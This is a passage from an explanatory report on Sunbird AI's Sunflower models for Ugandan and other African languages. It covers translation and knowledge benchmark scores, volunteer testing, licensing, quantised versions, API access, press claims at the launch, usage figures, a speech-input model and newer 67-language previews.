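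When translating from English, the larger NLLB model has a higher average score than the 14B, 0.637 to 0.583. Its lead is due to Kinyarwanda, where NLLB scores 0.753 and no chat model exceeds 0.581. A gap this large in only one language and one direction is odd. The table may contain an error, or the Kinyarwanda reference may happen to resemble machine translation.

The developers tested knowledge and reasoning with AfriMMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, history and mathematics. Averaged over Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, Sunflower 32B scored 41.7% and Sunflower 14B scored 35.6%. Unadapted Qwen3-32B scored 28.2%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 64.8%, a figure the developers took from an earlier study.

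Akera and colleagues write that the 32B model outperformed all the open models they compared it with. But their appendix includes Gemma 3 27B, which scored 43.1% and is missing from the main table. Sunflower was still ahead in Luganda, by 36.9% to 35.3%.

The improvement over Qwen3-32B may also be partly due to how the models format their answers. When the developers translated the questions into English, Qwen3-32B still scored only 31.9%, while Qwen2.5-7B, an older model less than a quarter of its size, scored 40.0%. Qwen3-32B is very unlikely to have learned less than that model, so it probably often failed to answer in the form the test required. Sunflower 32B scored 40.1% in English, slightly below its result in the African languages, whereas every other model in the comparison did better in English. Asking Sunflower 32B questions in Luganda or Swahili therefore does not seem to lower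 its accuracy.

### What volunteers found

Volunteers tried the models in person and through an online campaign with the hashtag #breakthesystem, which invited people to find bad translations. They reported that the models generally didn't understand slang and still invented facts after preference optimisation. The models would try to answer even when asked about something fictional, and they sometimes replied in the wrong language, such as answering Dhopadhola in Acholi.

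One of the sample answers in the paper seems to have this last fault. A user asks in Rutooro what to do about a child's fever, and Sunflower 14B gives sensible advice about drinking water. But its reply contains *oshemereire*, the Runyankole form for "you should", although the question used the Rutooro form of the same verb. A Rutooro speaker would probably understand the answer, and an automatic language check might well miss the Runyankole word because the two languages are so similar.

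The models translated best when given at least a full sentence. If a single word existed in several languages, they gave one meaning without mentioning the others, which makes Sunflower less useful as a dictionary. The models could also write code with comments in Ugandan languages, but some comments were unintelligible.

The developers added training examples to correct the problems volunteers reported, so the released models may be better than the ones the volunteers used. The paper doesn't report how many volunteers took part or how often each problem occurred.

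Native speakers also read the compared models' translations of whole SALT-31 scenes and found faults that a sentence-by-sentence score can miss. In the medical scene, "the patient" sometimes changed gender or number between sentences. Translations of official speeches mixed formal and colloquial language, and those of advice to farmers used urban terms for traditional practices. Nsumba and colleagues don't break these faults down by model, so it is unclear whether Sunflower makes fewer of them than the other models.

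### How much weight the scores can bear

The test has only 100 sentences per language, so small differences may be due to chance, and the developers give no margins of error. If scores for single sentences typically vary by 0.15 around their average, an average over 100 sentences is uncertain by about 0.015. Comparing two models on the same sentences reduces this uncertainty somewhat, but the five sentences of a scene resemble each other, which increases it. The 14B leads by less than 0.02 in six of its 24 wins, all of them in Bantu languages. The wins in non-Bantu languages are less likely to be due to chance. The 32B leads in 12 of the 14 Nilotic and Central Sudanic languages, by more than 0.04 each time.

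Each sentence has only one reference translation. In describing a later model, Sunbird AI warns that acceptable differences in wording, dialect or spelling can lower chrF and BLEU scores. Many Ugandan languages have several accepted spellings, so a model may score lower for a translation that a speaker would find good. A model trained on text with the same spelling conventions as the translators' would have an advantage. This might help Sunflower, since both its SALT training text and the test translations came from Sunbird AI's work with Makerere.

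Sunbird AI designed both the models and the test, which uses everyday Ugandan scenes that suit Sunflower's purpose. This makes the test reasonable for a Ugandan user choosing a translator, but less useful for judging translations of legal documents or science textbooks. Nsumba and colleagues recommend that native speakers assess a model before anyone relies on it in a real service.

### Newer rivals

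GPT-4o was already an old model when Sunflower came out, as OpenAI had released GPT-5 two months earlier. General models have improved a good deal since, but no known comparison tests them directly against either of the first Sunflower models. Sunbird AI has a Sunflower leaderboard on Hugging Face, but the company's descriptions of its 2026 models include no scores for other developers' models.

Independent tests give some idea of progress in Luganda. In *AfriScience-MT* (2026), a test of translating scientific texts, Gemini 3.1 beat GPT-4o by about three points out of 100 both into and out of Luganda. The results for English to Luganda in *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) are less clear. GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-4o on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words (44.9 to 40.8), but slightly lower on BLEU (14.3 to 14.9).

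Google's translation service beat every chat model in that second test, scoring 48.3 on chrF++ and 19.9 on BLEU. Akera and colleagues left it out of their comparison, although many Ugandans who want a Luganda translation would presumably try it first. Running Sunflower on the same test now would not be fair, because its training text included TICO-19, the collection of Covid-related translations the test is based on.

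The Ugandan Cultural Context Benchmark is also unsuitable for testing Sunflower, because the models' training text included it. In *UCCB Benchmark Evaluation Results* (2025), five general models answered its 1,039 questions, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 4.1 out of 5.

Gemini had already outperformed Sunflower in Luganda in 2025, so further progress by newer models in that language changes little. It is harder to tell whether they have caught up in languages such as Lugbara and Ateso, which neither of the 2026 translation tests covers.

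## Releasing, using and extending the models

People can download the Sunflower models from Hugging Face and run them, or use them online through Sunbird AI's chat website or its API, which lets other programs send requests to the models. The models have an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell them, provided they keep the licence and copyright notices and mark any files they change.

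Sunbird AI notes that users must log in to Hugging Face and accept conditions before they can download the 32B's files. In April 2026, Sunbird AI also required people to share their contact details before downloading the 14B. The form lets Sunbird AI see who is interested in the models, but it can't restrict access much, because the licence lets anyone who has the files post a copy elsewhere.

### Open source or open weights?

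*Uganda Launches AI Language Model That Beats ChatGPT at Local Languages* (Amonimo, 2025) describes Sunflower's approach as open source, and the licence supports that description. But the best-known definition of open source AI, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, requires developers to publish the training code as well as the parameters, and to describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent model.

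Sunflower is more accurately described as "open weights" than fully open, because not all of its training data is public. In August 2026, Sunbird AI had nine public datasets on Hugging Face, including SALT and SALT-31. They did not include ug40-instructions, which Sunbird AI names among the 14B model's datasets, or anything labelled as scanned books or radio transcripts. Copyright may be the reason, since out-of-print books are usually still protected. Outside developers can adapt Sunflower freely, but they cannot rebuild it or check whether an odd phrase in its Lugbara comes from an old Bible translation.

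### Running the models

At full precision, each parameter takes up two bytes, so the 14B model needs about 28 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card, more than most personal computers have. Quantisation compresses the model by storing each parameter less precisely. For example, if the largest number in a group of parameters is 0.635, an 8-bit version can divide the range from zero to 0.635 into 127 steps of 0.005. It then stores 0.1234 as 25 steps, which the program reads back as 0.125. This rounding makes each number slightly inaccurate but halves the space it takes up.

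Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B-W8A8* describes a version that also rounds the intermediate results of the model's calculations to 8 bits, which speeds it up. The file is 14 gigabytes. The page lists a minimum of 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, but a card that small can run the model only if part of the model stays in the computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower Quantized Inference* gives more realistic figures of about 16 gigabytes for 8-bit use and 10 for 4-bit.

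Sunbird AI also provides Sunflower-14B in GGUF, a format for programs such as Ollama that run models on ordinary computers. In *Sunflower-14B-GGUF*, it warns that the three smallest files, which are experimental, are unreliable for translation. It expects the 8-bit version to lose only a little quality but publishes no translation scores for it, so anyone planning to use that version for a language such as Ateso should first compare its output with the full model's.

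Developers who don't want to run a model themselves can use Sunbird AI's API. It is free to developers and researchers, within limits, and Sunbird AI asks high-volume commercial users to get in touch. The API accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so a developer can switch a program from OpenAI's API to Sunflower by changing little more than the address, the key and the model name.

According to Sunbird AI's guide *Sunflower Chat*, the 14B was the only chat model in the API in July 2026. By November, Sunbird AI had made a newer 9B model the default, and developers had to request the 14B by name. The 32B was no longer available through the API.

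### The launch and the press

Aminah Zawedde, permanent secretary of the Ministry of ICT, launched Sunflower at the AI for African Languages Conference in a Kampala hotel. The published proceedings, PMLR's *AI for African Languages Conference* (2025), date the conference to 10 October. *Uganda launches an Artificial Intelligence (AI) language model*, from Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, gives 11 October, as does Amonimo, who quotes the ministry. The 10th is more likely because PC Tech Magazine and iAfrica both place the launch at the conference.

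The ministry repeated a description of Sunflower as "the ChatGPT for Uganda", and Amonimo reported in a headline that it beat ChatGPT at local languages. The developers made a narrower claim based on translation scores, where Sunflower came first in 24 of 31 languages. The OpenAI model in the comparison was GPT-4o, which was already outdated. The translation test did not measure knowledge or the quality of advice, and GPT-4o scored far higher than Sunflower on the multiple-choice knowledge test.

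Some of the coverage also described plans as if they had already been carried out. The ministry expected that farmers "will receive weather updates" in their own languages, but Amonimo wrote that a farmer in Arua "can now get" them. A language model has no live weather data unless someone connects it to a source. In an example in Sunbird AI's July 2026 API guide, a user asks about the day's weather and Sunflower replies that it can't provide real-time updates. Akera and colleagues had reported encouraging early results from supplying the model with web search results, which could eventually provide current weather information.

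The conference proceedings list the technical paper as invited rather than contributed. Three of the six editors, Engineer Bainomugisha, Ernest Mwebaze and John Quinn, co-wrote it. Publication there adds little independent checking, though such overlap is common at small specialist conferences and doesn't make the results wrong.

### Who uses the models

In the month to mid-June 2026, Sunbird AI's 14B model had 3,680 downloads on Hugging Face and its 32B model had 323. In the month to mid-August, they had 869 and 36. The 14B's June figure may have been unusually high because Sunbird AI had updated the model in late May. The GGUF files, a compressed version of the 14B, had 118 downloads in the June count, and no other compressed version of either model had more than four.

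These download counts are a poor measure of use. One server may download the same model many times, while thousands of people can use the chat website without downloading anything. The counts also vary widely. One of Sunbird AI's older speech recognisers rose from 713 monthly downloads in June to 6,350 in August, although its files had not changed since the previous October.

At least one other group has built on the 14B model. Featherless AI's *sunflower-14b-sft-hash-english-16bit* (2026) lists a version from a developer called AiHub4MSRH-Hash, whose name suggests a project on maternal, sexual and reproductive health. The group released it in February 2026 and a second version in March. Both have "English" in their names, which is surprising for a model adapted to Ugandan languages, and the listing doesn't explain why. The GRPO version by the user TReV-89 is probably not independent of Sunbird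 AI, since that user also updates datasets in Sunbird AI's account.

Researchers outside Sunbird AI have made more visible use of its data than of its models. *Pearl-Chat*, the paper on a Luganda-only model, covers the SALT dataset but not Sunflower in its review of related work. No independent test of the Sunflower models seems to have appeared.

Sunbird AI's *Artificial Intelligence With Social Impact* describes a five-year agreement with the Ministry of ICT. The agreement is meant to add translation tools to the information system of the Parish Development Model, a programme to raise incomes in rural communities where many people don't speak English. Sunbird AI doesn't name Sunflower or say how many officials or citizens use the tools, so for now the agreement is evidence of official support rather than use.

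With Amara Hub, a local nonprofit, Sunbird AI built a service in northern Uganda that lets farmers who can't read English get and share market information by speaking. The service uses Sunbird AI's speech and translation APIs. According to Sunbird AI's *Language Support by Endpoint*, the translation API now runs on the 9B Sunflower model, so the farmers may be using Sunflower. Sunbird AI gives no figures for how many farmers use the service or how well it works.

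### A model that listens

Chatbots usually handle speech with a chain of two models. The first transcribes the recording, and the second answers the transcript but can't start until the first has finished.

Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Speech* describes a model that responds to speech without first transcribing it. The encoder from Whisper, the part that analyses sound, turns each second of speech into 50 lists of numbers. A small network called a projector joins these lists in groups of eight and converts each group into the form Sunflower 32B uses to represent a piece of text. Ten seconds of speech become about 63 converted groups, and Sunflower 32B responds to them as it would to typed words.

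On a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, the model typically produces its first token after 55 milliseconds, while the chain takes over a second. A caller in Gulu would also have to wait for the network and the rest of the answer.

The faster start barely reduces translation quality. Averaged over ten language directions, Sunflower-Speech scored 21.6 BLEU and the chain scored 22.0. Sunflower scored 24.8 with a perfect transcript, so speech recognition errors lowered both systems' scores by about three points.

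Transcription accuracy drops much more. In a typical Luganda recording, Sunflower-Speech got 16.7% of the words wrong, compared with 5.0% for a Whisper recogniser trained on the same data. In Ateso, the figures were 58.6% and 28.6%. Sunflower-Speech sometimes paraphrases or answers the speaker instead of writing down the words, presumably because the 32B model had learned to hold conversations. GRPO training made this less common, lowering the Luganda figure from 22.6% to 16.7%.

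Sunbird AI has a newer system for transcription alone, called SunflowerASR. Hu, Ouma and colleagues (2026) made it by training Whisper on 7,412 hours of speech in 51 African languages, as they describe in *Group Relative Policy Optimisation Improves Multilingual Speech Recognition in Low-Resource Languages*. On AfriVox-v2, a test of mostly spontaneous speech, it got 16.0% of the words wrong in Luganda, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 31.5% wrong.

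SunflowerASR did much worse on recordings from everyday settings in Uganda. Hu and colleagues also tested it on 32 Luganda clips from a bank's call centre, radio phone-ins and people giving feedback outside hospitals and government offices. It got 53% to 68% of the words wrong, depending on the setting. In the radio clips, only 13% of the characters were wrong, so many of the wrong words must have been close to the right ones. A reader could probably follow such a transcript, and Sunflower's training on imperfect transcripts should help it interpret one too. But the sample is small, and a bank that needs exact names and amounts could not rely on these transcripts.

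### Two models for the whole continent

In the summer of 2026, Sunbird AI released previews of two models that cover languages spoken far beyond Uganda. One of them, *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, covers 67 African languages, from Wolof in Senegal to Zulu in South Africa. The developers adapted it from a newer generation of Qwen through continued pretraining and fine-tuning, then used GRPO to reward translation quality, factual accuracy, following instructions and staying in the right language.

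The second preview, Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B, adapts a small Google model with about 5 billion parameters. It accepts text, images and up to 30 seconds of speech. The developers continued the model's pretraining, then trained it on transcription, then on a mixture of speech and text tasks, and finally with GRPO. Sunbird AI says the model covers 69 African languages, but the 69 languages in its translation test include French.

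Sunbird AI scored both previews on a test set called salt69. It includes all 31 languages of SALT-31 and, like SALT-31, has 100 examples per language. It is probably the same set of sentences with translations into more languages. Sunbird AI doesn't confirm this, however, and salt69 was not among its public datasets in August, so comparisons with the first Sunflower models are provisional. The table gives chrF averaged over both translation directions:

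| Language | Sunflower 32B | Sunflower 14B | Qwen3.5-based 9B | Gemma-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Luganda | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Runyoro | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Acholi | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Lugbara | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Ateso | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Kwamba | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Pokot | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
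| All 31 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

If both models were tested on the same sentences, the 9B nearly matches the 14B on Uganda's languages while covering twice as many languages. It averages 0.369 when translating from English, compared with 0.366 for the 14B, and 0.406 when translating into English, compared with 0.419. It is clearly behind only in languages such as Lugbara and Ateso, where SALT had given the 14B a large advantage over competing models.

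The Gemma-based model is much weaker, especially at comprehension. Its translations into English average 0.30, and those from Ateso score 0.22, which indicates very little comprehension. It transcribes Ateso better than it translates it, but it still gets 46% of the words wrong, which is poor but not useless.

The 9B model also covers Ik, one of the Ugandan languages missing from the original 31. Although Ik is listed as supported, the model scores only 0.18 in it and can hardly use the language.

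Sunbird AI warns that the weights of both previews will change and asks developers not to build production systems on them. Yet it has made the 9B preview the default in its own API. A developer who doesn't name a model in an API request may therefore get different translations when the weights change.

### Choosing a version and checking its output

Sunbird AI recommends the 14B for Ugandan languages, and the scores support this, though by a small margin. The 14B translates from English as well as the 32B and needs less than half the memory. The 32B is worth the extra memory mainly for translating into English from Nilotic and Central Sudanic languages. The 9B suits people who need other African languages or have a smaller graphics card. For Luganda or Swahili, a general chatbot may do as well as any Sunflower model.

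The wording of a request also matters, because the developers trained the 9B model on a fixed wording, "Translate to Luganda:" followed by the text. They recommend a temperature of zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next word, and advise switching off its reasoning mode, which they have not yet optimised.

Sunbird AI advises human review for medical, legal, financial and safety-critical uses in every language. A model with a good average score can still make dangerous mistakes. If it translates "Do not give this medicine to a baby" and drops the "not", chrF stays high because nearly all the letters still match. A clinic should therefore have a speaker check even its Luganda leaflets.

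In the weakest languages, a speaker should check all of the model's output before anyone uses it. Sunbird AI groups the 9B model's languages by whether its understanding of them is good, moderate or basic, with boundaries at chrF scores of roughly 0.50 and 0.36. Of the 31 original languages, 5 are in the good group, 13 in the moderate group and 13 in the basic group, which includes Alur, Karamojong and Ma'di. Mistakes are most frequent in the basic group, and an official in Kampala who doesn't speak those languages can't spot them.

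### What the wider models mean for the regional argument

Akera and colleagues had imagined AI reaching most of the world's languages through "a series of smaller, community-created models" rather than one central system. A single model for 67 languages, made in Kampala, is a step away from that idea. Much worse results in the Ugandan languages would have been good evidence for staying regional. The 9B's scores show no such decline on average, but its newer base model and different training could have offset any loss from adding languages.

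The 9B's scores also give a first hint of whether a model's knowledge of one language carries over to related languages across borders. Kupsabiny and Pokot, among the weakest languages in the first models, are closely related to Kenya's Kalenjin, which the 9B also covers. This hasn't helped much so far. The 9B scores 0.19 in Kupsabiny and 0.18 in Pokot, but it scores only 0.21 in Kalenjin, so there was little knowledge to carry over. Dhopadhola is related to Kenya's Luo, and the 9B scores 0.50 in Luo but only 0.34 in Dhopadhola. Having a larger related language doesn't seem to be enough if a language has little text of its own.

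A team in Kampala has an advantage in finding text and noticing mistakes in local languages, but for Wolof or Dinka it depends on data and speakers from elsewhere. The 9B model scores 0.34 in Wolof and 0.16 in Dinka. It does best in languages with far more text, such as Afrikaans (0.80) and Zulu (0.69), but Sunbird AI gives no scores for the unadapted Qwen model, which may already have performed well in them.

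In May 2026, Sunbird AI posted a 4B version of Qwen 3.5 trained only on Ugandan languages. Training the same 4B model on all 67 languages, with the Ugandan text unchanged, would show whether the additional languages improve or worsen its performance on Ugandan languages.
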